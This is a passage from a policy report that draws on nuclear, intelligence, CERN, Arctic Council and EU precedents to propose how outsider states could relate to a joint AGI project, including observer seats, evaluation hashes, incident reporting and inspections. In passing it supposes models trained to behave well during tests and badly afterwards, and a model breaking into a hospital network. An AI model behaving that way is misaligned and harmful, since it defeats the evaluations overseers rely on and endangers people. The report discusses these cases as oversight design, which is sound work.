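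The exemption did bring an outsider closer, because India accepted some limits that it would otherwise have refused. But it also showed that a large country with powerful friends could wait more than thirty years and then get most of the benefits on better terms. India has still not gained full acceptance. When it applied to join the suppliers' group in 2016, China led the opposition, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

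### Did the treaty work?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. There are now nine, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Besides the original five, only Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them, while about 190 states have joined the treaty.

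These numbers do not show how much the treaty itself achieved. Many members could not have built a bomb or did not want one, and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to try. But the treaty also offered governments promises from their neighbours, backed by inspections, which they could not get by restraint alone. A state that would build a bomb only if its rival did can gain from a rule that binds both, even if five distant powers are exempt. Inspections make it harder to cheat unnoticed.

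Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". The main evidence for the charge is that all five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited by Geo News. But Russia and the United States still hold 90% of the total, and some states are expanding their arsenals.

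The non-nuclear-weapon states once had a way to press for more. After 25 years, the parties had to decide by simple majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a limited time. Almost all of the members were non-nuclear-weapon states, so they could have offered only a short extension and asked for disarmament before the next one. In May 1995 they agreed to make the treaty permanent. In return they got a stronger review process, a programme of disarmament aims that included a ban on nuclear tests, and a resolution on the Middle East, which America's Best History summarises as a call for a zone free of all weapons of mass destruction.

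The two most concrete promises remain unfulfilled. States signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. Members without nuclear weapons can complain about this at the review conferences held roughly every five years, but they can no longer let the treaty expire.

The treaty's review conferences need unanimous approval to adopt a final document, and last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the latest conference ended without one on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft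 no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected sites.

By then the draft contained few demands on the nuclear-weapon states. Negotiators had removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. They had also removed any mention of North Korea's nuclear programme.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional issues, because one such issue deadlocked each of the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences. That would make agreement easier, but Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, also sees divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. A nuclear-weapon state was party to the dispute in all three years. The United States blocked the 2015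 text over a conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. The treaty stays in force when a conference fails, so the nuclear-weapon states lose little, while the non-nuclear-weapon states are left without new commitments.

### Iran's position

Iran is still a member. Its foreign ministry said on 23 November 2026 that it had made no decision to leave, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. But Iran no longer meets an important part of its obligations. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since the attacks of June 2025. On 29 November its nuclear chief repeated that inspectors could not return until the IAEA condemned the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*.

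The dispute over Iran's compliance began before the war. IAEA inspectors had spent years investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began its attacks, the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto its decisions.

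Some Iranian politicians now use the treaty's two classes as an argument for leaving it. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) describes an October statement in which the hardline Paydari Front objected to a system of haves and have-nots and claimed that recent wars proved that Iran needs a deterrent. Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports that other members of parliament complain that Iran never received the civil technology it was promised. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, agrees that the system has double standards but wants Iran to stay. In an article that the Iranian news site Tabnak summarises, he warns that Iran would be more exposed to attack after leaving the treaty and before it had a usable weapon.

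### A closed upper tier in an AGI project

Forethought's plan is more open than the NPT because it would deny later members only the founders' special powers. A project that let only its founders build AGI would be much closer to the NPT. Its rules would exclude applicants from the upper tier from the first day, since none could meet the condition for promotion. The NPT's record suggests that most states might join anyway, but they would be giving up more than they did in 1970.

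Nuclear weapons have almost no everyday use, and Germany and Japan became rich without them, but a country without AGI might fall further behind each year in industry, medicine and defence. A joint AGI project would therefore have to share far more than the nuclear powers did, and its promises would need the deadlines and checks that Article VI lacks. The NPT also commits the nuclear powers to work towards giving up their weapons, whereas an AGI project would exist to build AGI.

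A qualifying date set in the future could encourage states to rush to meet it. Suppose the founders announced that any state with a frontier model by the end of next year could join the upper tier. Tarvonia would then have a strong reason to start the largest training run it could afford. A past date avoids this, as it did in the 1968 treaty, but it rewards the states that moved fastest and gives Tarvonia nothing to work towards.

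Tarvonia might then copy India by staying out, building up its own programme and waiting for an offer, though China would be better placed to do so. If the treaty had no status for a capable outsider that accepted some limits, the core might eventually invent one in a side deal, and members that had given up their own programmes would ask why they had not held out too. Forethought's "good standing" is such a status, but it requires an outsider to avoid all unapproved frontier training, whereas India's exemption did not require it to stop making weapons.

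Outsiders could protect themselves by refusing to make the arrangement permanent. It could lapse every ten years unless a majority of all participating states, with one vote each, renewed it. The core would then have to keep its promises to get renewal. The founders would object that a lapse could restart the race, and a similar concern was a reason for extending the NPT indefinitely. And if the core already had AGI, it might not care whether the outsiders renewed.

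Verification would also be harder than under the NPT, because a state can prove that it has no bomb more easily than it can prove that it trains no large model. Bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, take large plants to produce and can leave traces for years. Inspectors can also weigh them. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. But it can't say how much survived, because Iran has refused it access.

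A training run uses the same kinds of chips and buildings as ordinary computing. Inspectors could look for the chips and electricity that a very large run needs, but the finished model is a file that someone can secretly copy and store almost anywhere. South Africa could show its production records and account for its uranium. If Tarvonia had trained a dangerous model before joining, it could not prove that it had kept no copy, even if it deleted the weights in front of inspectors.

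## Intelligence sharing in circles, from Five Eyes outward

Inspectors can't reliably find a copied model file, so the members of a joint AGI project would have to trust one another to keep secrets. Intelligence alliances have decades of experience with this problem. The Five Eyes countries share most of their signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) with one another, and much less with more than 30 other countries. All five are among the nine founders Forethought proposes for a joint project. No country has joined Five Eyes since 1956, but several outsiders have become close partners on particular subjects.

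### How two parties became five

American and British code-breakers worked together during the Second World War. On 5 March 1946 the two countries signed the agreement now called UKUSA to continue that work, according to the *UKUSA Agreement Release* from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA is the American signals intelligence agency, and GCHQ is its British counterpart.

The agreement took in Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA. A revised text from the mid-1950s, in NSA's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (2010), gave these three countries an intermediate status, as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. They had to accept the alliance's security regulations without reservation, and Britain would work with them only as long as they obeyed them. Commonwealth membership alone did not qualify a country for cooperation,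 since India was also a member.

Their terms also differed. Canada had its own national centre, and the United States only had to hear Britain's views before making arrangements with Canada. Australia's centre in Melbourne was a joint organisation with Britain and New Zealand, under GCHQ's technical control, and American arrangements with it needed British approval. NSA now calls all three countries second parties. Their rise resembles staged accession, but all three had already been partners in the war, so it is weak evidence of a newcomer's chances.

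### What each circle shares

| Circle | What it shares | Who controls sharing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second parties: the Five Eyes | Nearly all intercepts, results and methods, without waiting for a request | Each producer, within agreed rules | Declassified texts from the 1940s and 1950s |
| Third parties: agencies of more than 30 countries | Selected intelligence and equipment, in exchange for access or data | Separate deals; in the 1950s the US and UK had to agree on each | Declassified rules and leaked documents |
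| "Nine Eyes": the five plus Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway | Mobile phone data from Afghanistan | NSA ran the shared system | A 2013 press report, explained by a leaked slide |
| "Fourteen Eyes": those nine plus Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden | Military and counterterrorism intelligence | NSA led the group; each agency chose what to share | Leaked documents up to 2013 |

Even the two founders protected their methods more than their results. Under the 1950s text, a party needed the other's agreement to withhold a result, but to withhold a method it only had to notify the other and describe what it was keeping back.

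Third parties often give access in exchange for intelligence. Leaked documents listed in Statewatch's *USA-NSA* describe several third parties that let the NSA install surveillance equipment on fibre-optic cables.

The evidence for the Fourteen Eyes is fairly strong. The Intercept's *The Powerful Global Spy Alliance You Never Knew Existed* (2018) draws on the NSA's internal newsletter and reports that nine members formed the group in 1982 to monitor the Soviet military. It grew to 14 members after the September 2001 attacks. A separate leaked text, published by the digital rights group EFF (2014), lists the same members.

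The Nine Eyes were probably an early stage of a coalition for the war in Afghanistan, rather than a permanent circle between the Five Eyes and the Fourteen Eyes. The coalition started with nine members in 2009 and had 14 by January 2013. British minutes from 2009, quoted by The Daily Dot, describe the Germans as "a little grumpy" at not being invited. Germany joined the following year. A useful contribution did not guarantee a place, since Poland never joined even though a leaked chart credits its troops with about 71 million phone records in one month, more than France's 62 million in a similar period.

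### The working rules

The need-to-know rule limits each secret to people whose work requires it. The 1946 regulations in NSA's *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (2010) also required recipients to have a security clearance, and required both countries to keep the number of cleared people to an absolute minimum. They barred anyone likely to pass the material to a person who could profit from it commercially. An AGI project that hired private companies, as Forethought proposes, would have to give its most valuable secrets to people who could profit from them in this way.

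Under originator control, whoever produced a piece of information decides whether a recipient may pass it on. The United States could not give British intercepts to Australia without British consent, and Britain was likewise bound. A US–UK arrangement of 1950, published by the U.S. State Department, applied the same principle to sharing classified military information with third nations. Each country could still release information that was entirely its own.

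The usual penalty for breaking this rule is losing future intelligence. In 2008, India joined a Pacific group led by the NSA and received selected top-secret material. According to The Intercept, it began leaking some of this after the Mumbai attacks that November, at times almost daily. The NSA warned India and then restricted what it sent, but India was still in the group in 2013. The penalty deters partners to some extent because old intelligence loses value and they want more. It would be a much weaker deterrent to a state that already had a model's weights.

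Originator control also cannot stop a recipient from passing on a conclusion without its source. Germany's foreign intelligence service and the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines. According to The Economist's *To your good stealth*, Germany told its partners in Maximator, a European eavesdropping alliance, about the machines' flaws without revealing how it knew.

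Sharing by topic lets a state cooperate closely on one subject and little on another. The Pacific group, for example, shared counterterrorism intelligence over a network that included Thailand and Singapore. Neither country needed access to Five Eyes intelligence on Russia to take part. Because the sharing was limited to one topic, it also brought them no closer to full membership.

### Germany and Japan

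Belonging to an outer circle did not protect Germany from surveillance by the inner one. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. According to ECFR, a European think tank, some analysts called the outcry the worst transatlantic crisis since the invasion of Iraq. Leaked papers summarised by Statewatch also describe an American court order to spy on Germany, which was a member of the Fourteen Eyes at the time.

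The German government then sought a no-spying agreement with Washington, wanting the protection that the inner five supposedly had rather than membership. Newsday describes the 1946 agreement as including a promise not to spy, but the main clauses of the 1950s version contain no such promise. Those clauses cover foreign communications, and their definition of a foreign country excludes the United States and the Commonwealth.

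The talks failed. President Obama had announced in January 2014 that the United States would not monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose, and in May he said that it had no blanket no-spying agreement with any country. Germany therefore got a unilateral assurance that included an exception and that any later president could withdraw.

Japan turned down an invitation to the Pacific group. According to a March 2007 NSA document cited by The Intercept, it did so because its participation might become public. An outsider and the existing members may thus each doubt the other's ability to keep secrets. Some Japanese politicians have since wanted Japan to become a "sixth eye", and Taro Kono raised the idea publicly as defence minister in 2020.

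Japan has become a more credible partner since then. In July 2026 it launched a central intelligence body, which some critics see as a departure from its pacifist ideals (Yeung and Asada, 2026, *Japan is launching its first centralized intelligence agency since WWII. Here’s why*). The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that Japan's foreign ministry will adopt secrecy criteria modelled on those of the Five Eyes. The ministry plans to give fewer officials access to secrets and to spend about $92.5 million on secure communications in 2027.

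The prospect of closer cooperation may have encouraged these reforms, but Japan also had its own reasons. *Japan Moves to Centralize Intelligence amid Mounting Strategic Challenges* mentions Chinese export restrictions, disinformation, cyberattacks and poor coordination between agencies. The Five Eyes governments have welcomed the changes and reportedly offered support, but they have not announced a sixth member. Martin (2026), in *The Implications of Japan's New National Intelligence Bureau*, sees opportunities for deeper cooperation, which would not require membership.

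No country is publicly known to have moved from an outer circle into the inner five in seventy years, even though some allies have been capable and willing. This is strong evidence that the inner circle is closed in practice, but much about the alliance remains secret, and outsiders may have come closer than the public record shows. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* notes, for example, that the United States has never published its 1966 agreement with Australia on the Pine Gap intelligence base.

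### AUKUS in late 2026

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States set up AUKUS in 2021 to share military technology. Canada and New Zealand were left out, although they also belong to the Five Eyes. Under Pillar I of the pact, Australia will acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Naval reactor technology is among the most closely guarded American technologies, and before AUKUS the United States had shared it only with Britain, starting in 1958.

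That access has limits. The two suppliers intend to deliver the reactors as sealed, welded units that never need refuelling, so Australia can use them without handling the fuel. Australia also plans to buy three used American submarines instead of a mix of new and used ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. American and British submarines are due to start rotating through an Australian base in 2027.

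Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI, and is more open. In 2024 the three governments said they were considering cooperation with Japan and were consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea about individual projects. One of their criteria for partners was the ability to protect sensitive information. An invited country would join a project without becoming a member of AUKUS or gaining access to the submarine secrets.

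This openness has so far produced little. The three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first signature project only on 30 May 2026. It will develop sensors, weapons and other equipment for underwater drones, with the first due in service in 2027. The UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* describes equipment for the three members' fleets and mentions no other country. By about October the governments had not said what would follow, according to Shephard Media's *Five years on*.

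National Law Review's *AUKUS Announces Its First Pillar II Signature Project* (2026) reports a promise to widen licence-free defence trade among Australia, the UK and the US, as well as criticism of Pillar II's slow progress. In December, *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, judged that Pillar II had set up important mechanisms but still had to deliver results. It recommends that the partners choose priorities using scenarios they develop together, according to Newsroom America's *ASPI Report Calls for Common Decision Framework* (2026). A promise to invite other countries later gives them little assurance without a date, since even these three close allies needed five years to agree on a first project.

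### Sorting an AGI project's secrets

An AGI project would have at least three kinds of secret: model weights, training methods and safety findings. The intelligence rules, though not written with AI in mind, suggest sharing each with a different circle.

| Secret | Who needs it | How far it could travel |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The few people who run and protect the system | Guarded data centres in the core |
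| Training methods | Engineers, each for their own part of the work | The core's laboratories, in separate parts |
| Detailed safety findings | People who must reproduce or repair a fault | The core, plus outside specialists working on that fault |
| General warnings and tested defences | Anyone who trains or runs similar models | All states, often as soon as a defence is ready |

Most members could use the system without a copy of the weights, so a strict need-to-know rule would keep the weights even from most governments in the core. A project could put the weights in sealed hardware abroad, much as Australia will receive sealed reactors. But a state that extracted the weights could copy them without limit, which it could not do with a reactor.

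Training methods are easier to divide. A member that makes chips needs to know what calculations the chips must perform, but not how the project selects its training data. Under a similar UKUSA rule, Canada, Australia and New Zealand received only technical material relevant to their tasks. Such a rule would be hard to enforce in an AGI project, where someone may be able to explain a good idea in a short conversation.

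The core can share safety findings with outer circles sooner because it benefits when others use them. Suppose the project discovers that a common training technique makes models behave well during tests and badly afterwards. If Tarvonia's company uses the same technique, a warning could prevent an accident that would also harm the core. Tarvonia could report its own failures in return. It might then belong to the inner circle for safety while remaining far from getting access to the weights.

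But some safety findings reveal capabilities. From a report that a model broke into a hospital network in two hours, a rival would learn what such systems can do, and details of the model's size would suggest how much computing power the rival needs. Anyone who has instructions for bypassing a safeguard can use them in an attack until the project fixes the flaw. If the fix depends on a new training technique, explaining it may help others build a stronger model.

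The project could remove such details before sharing a finding. The 1946 regulations similarly let an official without clearance receive an item in an emergency if it was worded to hide its source. But a vague warning is hard to check, and China might suspect the core of exaggerating a danger to make China stop training. A trusted group of outside scientists could examine the full evidence and vouch for the warning, but they would also learn the details that were removed.

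Each added recipient raises the risk of a leak. As an illustration, suppose every state holding a secret has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five states, 25% for 14 and 45% for 30. Real risks are neither equal nor independent, and if a project admitted its most trusted partners first, later partners would add more risk than earlier ones.

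The number of people with access may matter more for security than the number of member states. Snowden, whose leak exposed the outer circles, had worked inside the American system, at the core. A project with two member states and 10,000 cleared engineers could be less secure than one with ten member states and 500 in total.

The damage from a leak also depends on what leaks. A leaked general warning does the project almost no harm, because it meant to publish the warning anyway, but if the weights leak, it may lose its entire lead and its control over how anyone uses the system. Even a 10% yearly risk of a leak could therefore be acceptable for safety findings, while a 1% risk might be far too high for weights.

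## Observer and associate status

An observer seat is one way a joint AGI project could regularly warn a state about safety problems without ever trusting it with the weights. An observer can usually attend some meetings, read some documents, speak when the chair allows it and suggest projects. It has no vote, and the members can keep contracts, staff posts and restricted data for themselves. An associate has more rights than an observer and usually pays for them.

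Some organisations offer observer or associate status as a step towards membership, as CERN, the European physics laboratory, has mostly done since 2010. Others, such as the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with Arctic territory, offer it as a substitute for membership.

### CERN's ladder

In June 2010 CERN's governing council opened membership to states anywhere in the world and created a new associate status. It also decided to phase out observer status for states, according to the minutes in CERN's *Hundred and Fifty-Fifth Session of Council* (2010). The table combines CERN's description of each status with the financial terms in *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (2017) by Tsesmelis, who was then in charge of CERN's relations with associates and non-members. CERN revised parts of the policy in 2019.

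| Status | Yearly dues | Council sessions | Jobs and contracts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | No membership dues, though most had already helped to pay for CERN's equipment | Open sessions, no vote | Separate agreements cover scientific work | None |
| Associate | At least 10% of a member's share, and at least 1 million Swiss francs | All but closed sessions, no vote | Fixed-term posts; contracts up to a ceiling linked to dues | None |
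| Associate in the pre-stage to membership | At least 25% of a member's share at first, then rising; the same minimum | As for associates, plus sessions on European strategy | As for associates, plus a few permanent posts in exceptional cases | Normally two to five years |
| Member | A share based on national income | All, with a vote | All posts and contracts | None |

A state can skip the observer stage, but it must spend at least two years in the pre-stage before the Council decides on membership. The state needs a solid base in particle physics, sufficiently developed industry and a government committed to basic research. Membership must also benefit both sides, which leaves the Council some discretion.

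Israel became an observer in 1991, when CERN did not yet admit non-European members. It expressed interest in membership in 2008 and gained access to restricted sessions on the main accelerator in 2009. On 16 September 2011 it signed an agreement to become an associate member in the pre-stage to membership. *Israel becomes associate member of CERN* (AFP, 2011) reported a limit of €435,000 per project on Israeli companies' bids and mentioned French fears of competition for larger contracts. On 12 December 2013 the Council nevertheless voted unanimously to admit Israel (CERN, 2013), and it raised the Israeli flag the following month.

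*Israel joins CERN* (Feder, 2014) reports that Israel's dues then rose about fourfold, to 13.1 million francs in 2014. This fits the starting rate of 25% in the pre-stage. Israel's 20 years as an observer show how long that status can last when it offers no path to membership. After CERN changed its rules in 2010, Israel became a member in less than four years.

Serbia, Estonia and Slovenia have also moved from the pre-stage to membership, but Cyprus has not. It applied in 2009 and entered the pre-stage in 2016. CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Cyprus* (2025) describes an inspection that found that Cyprus had met its obligations, but that its physics community was too small and needed more funding. Cyprus then became an ordinary associate at its own request. CERN had created this option only in 2023, when Cyprus had already been in the pre-stage for seven years.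 The pre-stage normally lasts at most five.

The United States and Japan, the two richest observers, have not advanced beyond that status, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. CERN gave them new observer rights for an upgrade of the accelerator, the United States in 2020 and Japan in 2024. Their scientists can already work at CERN under separate agreements, so their governments have less reason to pay for membership. An agenda from CERN (2019) includes the question of how to encourage heavily involved non-members to take up a formal status. An AGI project that gave non-members generous access to its models could face the same problem.

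### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

Russia had been an observer since 1991 and had applied for associate membership. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The resolution (CERN, 2022) required the votes of two-thirds of the 23 member states in a closed session, which neither Russia nor Ukraine, an associate since 2016, had the right to attend.

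The scientific work took much longer to end. Later that month CERN stopped exchanging money, materials and staff with Russia, but a five-year cooperation agreement remained in force. CERN (2023) announced that it would let the agreement expire on 30 November 2024. Russian scientists could stay if they belonged to an institution outside Russia.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year in running costs, and promised equipment and other contributions worth 50 million francs.

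CERN made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow. The two organisations had observer seats in each other's governing bodies, but in March 2022 CERN suspended the institute's seat and stopped using its own. Their cooperation agreement remained in place, although they cannot start new projects. Critics of the exception point out that Russia provides nearly 80% of the institute's budget, while supporters of the exception want to keep communication open.

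CERN's members suspended Russia's observer status because its invasion of Ukraine violated the UN Charter and CERN's founding values. They did not accuse Russia of breaking the laboratory's rules. A government with an observer seat in an AGI project could likewise lose it over a war or another dispute unrelated to AI.

### China at the Arctic Council

The Arctic Council's members put off decisions on new observers in 2009 and again in 2011, according to *Non-Arctic States* (2012). At the 2011 meeting, in Nuuk, they at least agreed on criteria. They admitted China and five other states at Kiruna on 15 May 2013. The rules published by the Arctic Council (2013) ask how far an applicant:

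- accepts and supports the Council's objectives
- recognises the Arctic states' sovereignty and jurisdiction in the Arctic
- recognises that existing law, notably the law of the sea, governs the Arctic Ocean
- respects the values, interests and culture of Arctic Indigenous peoples and other inhabitants
- has shown that it is willing and able to contribute, including financially, to Indigenous organisations' work
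- has shown Arctic interests and relevant expertise
- has shown that it can support the Council's work, partly by raising Arctic concerns in global bodies

The members must consider these points but are not bound by them, so they can admit an applicant that falls short on one or reject an applicant that satisfies them all. An observer keeps its status only as long as all the ministers agree, so any one of the eight states can end it.

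As an observer at the Arctic Council, China can attend meetings unless senior officials decide otherwise, and it receives any document that the members have not restricted. Under the Council's manual for observers, they sit beside the main table and may speak after the members and six Indigenous organisations, at the chair's discretion. China can propose a project only through one of those members or organisations. Observers together cannot normally pay more towards a project than the members do, which stops a rich observer from buying control of it. The heads of the members' delegations may meet privately at any time.

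China cannot become a member of the Arctic Council, however well it behaves, because it has no Arctic territory. *Non-state observers* (2024) argues that observers are not directly part of the Council. Chater's *Explaining Non-Arctic States in the Arctic Council* (2016) concludes that they are weak actors there.

Chater's conclusion is about observers' influence on the Council. There is little evidence that the seat changed China's own policy. In its first Arctic policy paper, published in January 2018, the Chinese government accepted the Arctic states' sovereignty, which is one of the criteria for observers. But it also called China a "near-Arctic state" and stressed its rights to navigate, fish and do research in the region. China had already joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996, so it gave up little by recognising the law of the sea again.

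China accepted a more concrete limit outside the Council in October 2018, when it signed an agreement with nine other parties, including the United States and Russia, to keep commercial fishing fleets out of the central Arctic Ocean for an initial 16 years. China negotiated that agreement as a full party, whereas only the eight Arctic states negotiated the three binding agreements that came out of the Council. Nobody was fishing commercially there at the time, so China gave up little, but the agreement still suggests that a state is more likely to accept a binding limit it helped write.

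### An observer seat for an AGI project

The main proposals for a joint AGI project contain little about letting outsiders observe the core's work. WAICO provides for observers, but it has no model weights to protect. The observer seat sketched here would carry no vote and no access to weights or training methods. It would be meant to reassure a government that might otherwise race out of fear of what the core was building. A government that wanted AGI for profit or power would gain much less from it.

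#### Safety reviews

At a safety review, an observer could hear the core's experts argue about whether to continue training a model or release it, and see whether their governments overruled them. It would also learn the project's timetable and internal disagreements, which could help a rival plan its own programme.

Core members could make the observers' seat worthless by settling everything before the review. A treaty cannot prevent private conversations, but it can provide that decisions take legal effect only at the review. Data-centre operators could then start a frontier training run only after receiving the review's signed record, including any objections. Observers would sign only to confirm that they had attended. If they refused to sign or stayed away, proof that the core had invited them would be enough after two days, so they could not block a run by withholding their signatures.

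#### Evaluation results

Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Good results would reassure an observer that the core could control its system, but bad ones might frighten it into speeding up its own programme. Detailed scores would also reveal the model's strengths and the weak points in its safeguards. The core could reveal less by reporting only whether a model had crossed danger levels agreed in advance, and the observer could choose some of the tests from a common list.

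The core might still test a harmless model and then run a different one. To prevent this, it could give observers a hash of the tested weights, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the weights from it. Inspectors could check that the model in use had the same hash as the tested one. The project would have to declare each update and retest the model if the change was significant.

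#### Incident reports

Observers could use reports of accidents and near misses to judge whether the core was losing control and to protect their own networks. These reports could also expose flaws the core had not yet repaired, so the first report could describe the event and the danger to others, and leave the technical cause until later.

A project could hide an accident by deciding that it did not count as an incident. The treaty should therefore define incidents as events that leave a trace, such as an emergency shutdown or a model's connection to a forbidden network. The core would have to report these within, say, 72 hours. Inspectors could compare the reports with shutdown records, and employees could be protected from losing their jobs for telling observers about omissions.

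#### Resident inspectors

Inspectors living near the data centres would give the strongest reassurance, because the observer would not have to rely on the core's account. They would also be the greatest security risk, since they would learn the layout of the sites and who worked there. The core would be unlikely to accept Chinese engineers in a building that held the model weights, and China might not trust inspectors from Five Eyes countries. Both might accept inspectors from a third country, who could see records of computing use but not the models.

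The share of chip use that inspectors must explain can be estimated. Suppose the core declares a million chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and inspectors can explain 95% of their use. The unexplained 5%, equivalent to 50,000 chips, could complete a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP, Forethought's threshold, in about 19 months. If inspectors could explain 99%, the same run would take about eight years. But accounting for the declared chips would not reveal a run at an undeclared site. To find one, inspectors would also need the chipmakers' delivery records, to check whether any chips were missing from the declared sites.

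#### Promotion and suspension

For Tarvonia, the seat could be a step towards membership. Its time as an observer could count towards the two clean inspections that Project B requires, and the treaty could require members to decide on its application within five years. Cyprus's experience suggests that the treaty should also say what happens if they reject it. For China, the seat might never lead to promotion, and the treaty should say so, because China might otherwise give up its own training runs in the hope of a promotion that the core did not intend to grant.

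CERN suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. If an AGI project could do the same, an observer might lose access to information during a crisis, when it had most reason to fear the core members. The treaty could require incident reports and inspections to continue for a year after any suspension. The core members could still breach the treaty and expel the inspectors, but the observer would notice and have time to react. Reciprocal seats would give the core members a reason not to expel inspectors. If China were an observer and had admitted the core members' inspectors to its own data centres, it could expel them in response, and the core members could no longer inspect China's programme.

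## European Union enlargement and rewards given in stages

CERN normally limits a candidate's pre-stage to five years. Candidates for the European Union usually wait longer and have to change far more of their law, for a much larger reward. More than twenty countries have tried to meet the EU's conditions since the 1990s, with very different results, so their record helps show when the prospect of membership changes what a government does.

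### From application to entry

EU leaders set the basic conditions for membership at a summit in Copenhagen in 1993. An applicant needs stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needs a market economy that can withstand competition inside the Union, and the ability to apply all EU law. A further criterion, which an applicant can do nothing to meet, is whether the Union can absorb another member. Emerson, Lazarević and colleagues write in *A Template for Staged Accession to the EU* (2021) that members have used this criterion to delay enlargement.

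Accession then follows these steps:

1. Any European state that respects the EU's values may apply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives its opinion, and the member governments decide unanimously whether to make the state a candidate.
2. The governments agree, again unanimously, to open negotiations. The Commission screens the candidate's laws to find where they differ from EU law.
3. The two sides negotiate 33 policy chapters, grouped into six clusters. (Two further chapters cover institutions and leftover matters.) The "fundamentals" cluster, which includes the courts and basic rights, opens first and closes last.
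4. The candidate must meet benchmarks, which are specific tests of its laws and conduct. The interim benchmarks on democracy and the rule of law come before it can start closing chapters, as Interfax-Ukraine's *EC releases annual enlargement report on Ukraine's EU path* (2026) explains.
5. The European Parliament gives its consent, all the governments sign an accession treaty, and every member state and the candidate ratify it by parliamentary vote or referendum.

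Opening six clusters and closing 33 chapters takes at least 39 unanimous decisions, not counting the treaty. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing for a reason unrelated to the candidate's reforms, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. Real vetoes are not independent, because a government with a grievance tends to block every step until it gets what it wants.

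In 2019 President Macron of France insisted he would block any enlargement until the EU had reformed itself, according to AP's *It’s ‘Super Tuesday’ for EU enlargement as 4 candidates move forward* (2026). The Commission responded in February 2020 with a revised procedure, which introduced the clusters and made progress reversible. If a candidate backslides, the members can suspend negotiations in one area or altogether, reopen closed chapters, cut funding, and withdraw access to EU programmes or markets. The Commission also wanted some penalties to take effect unless a large majority of members objected. Since steps forward still need unanimity, that rule would make it much easier to set a candidate back than to advance it.

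### When a government complies

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by conditionality*, explain candidates' behaviour with what they call the external incentives model. A government adopts EU rules if it expects the reward to be worth more than the political cost at home. They state the condition in words, but it can take the form of an inequality:

*p* × *δᵗ* × *R* > *C*

*R* is the value of the reward, and *p* is the chance of receiving it after complying. The government waits *t* years for the reward and values something a year away at a fraction *δ* of its value today. *C* is the value of what the government loses at home by complying, such as votes, the goodwill of coalition partners or some of its own power.

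For example, an AGI project offers Tarvonia full membership in five years if Tarvonia closes its training programme now. Membership is worth 100 to Tarvonia's government, the loss from closure is 40, and *δ* is 0.95. If Tarvonia sees an 80% chance that the project will keep its word, the offer is worth 0.8 × 0.95⁵ × 100, or about 62, and Tarvonia accepts. If it sees only a 40% chance, the same offer is worth about 31, and Tarvonia refuses.

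The threat to withhold the reward must also be credible. If Tarvonia sees an 80% chance of entry after closing its programme but a 30% chance even if it keeps the programme, closing it adds only 50 percentage points. That increase is worth about 39 to Tarvonia, slightly too little to make closing worthwhile.

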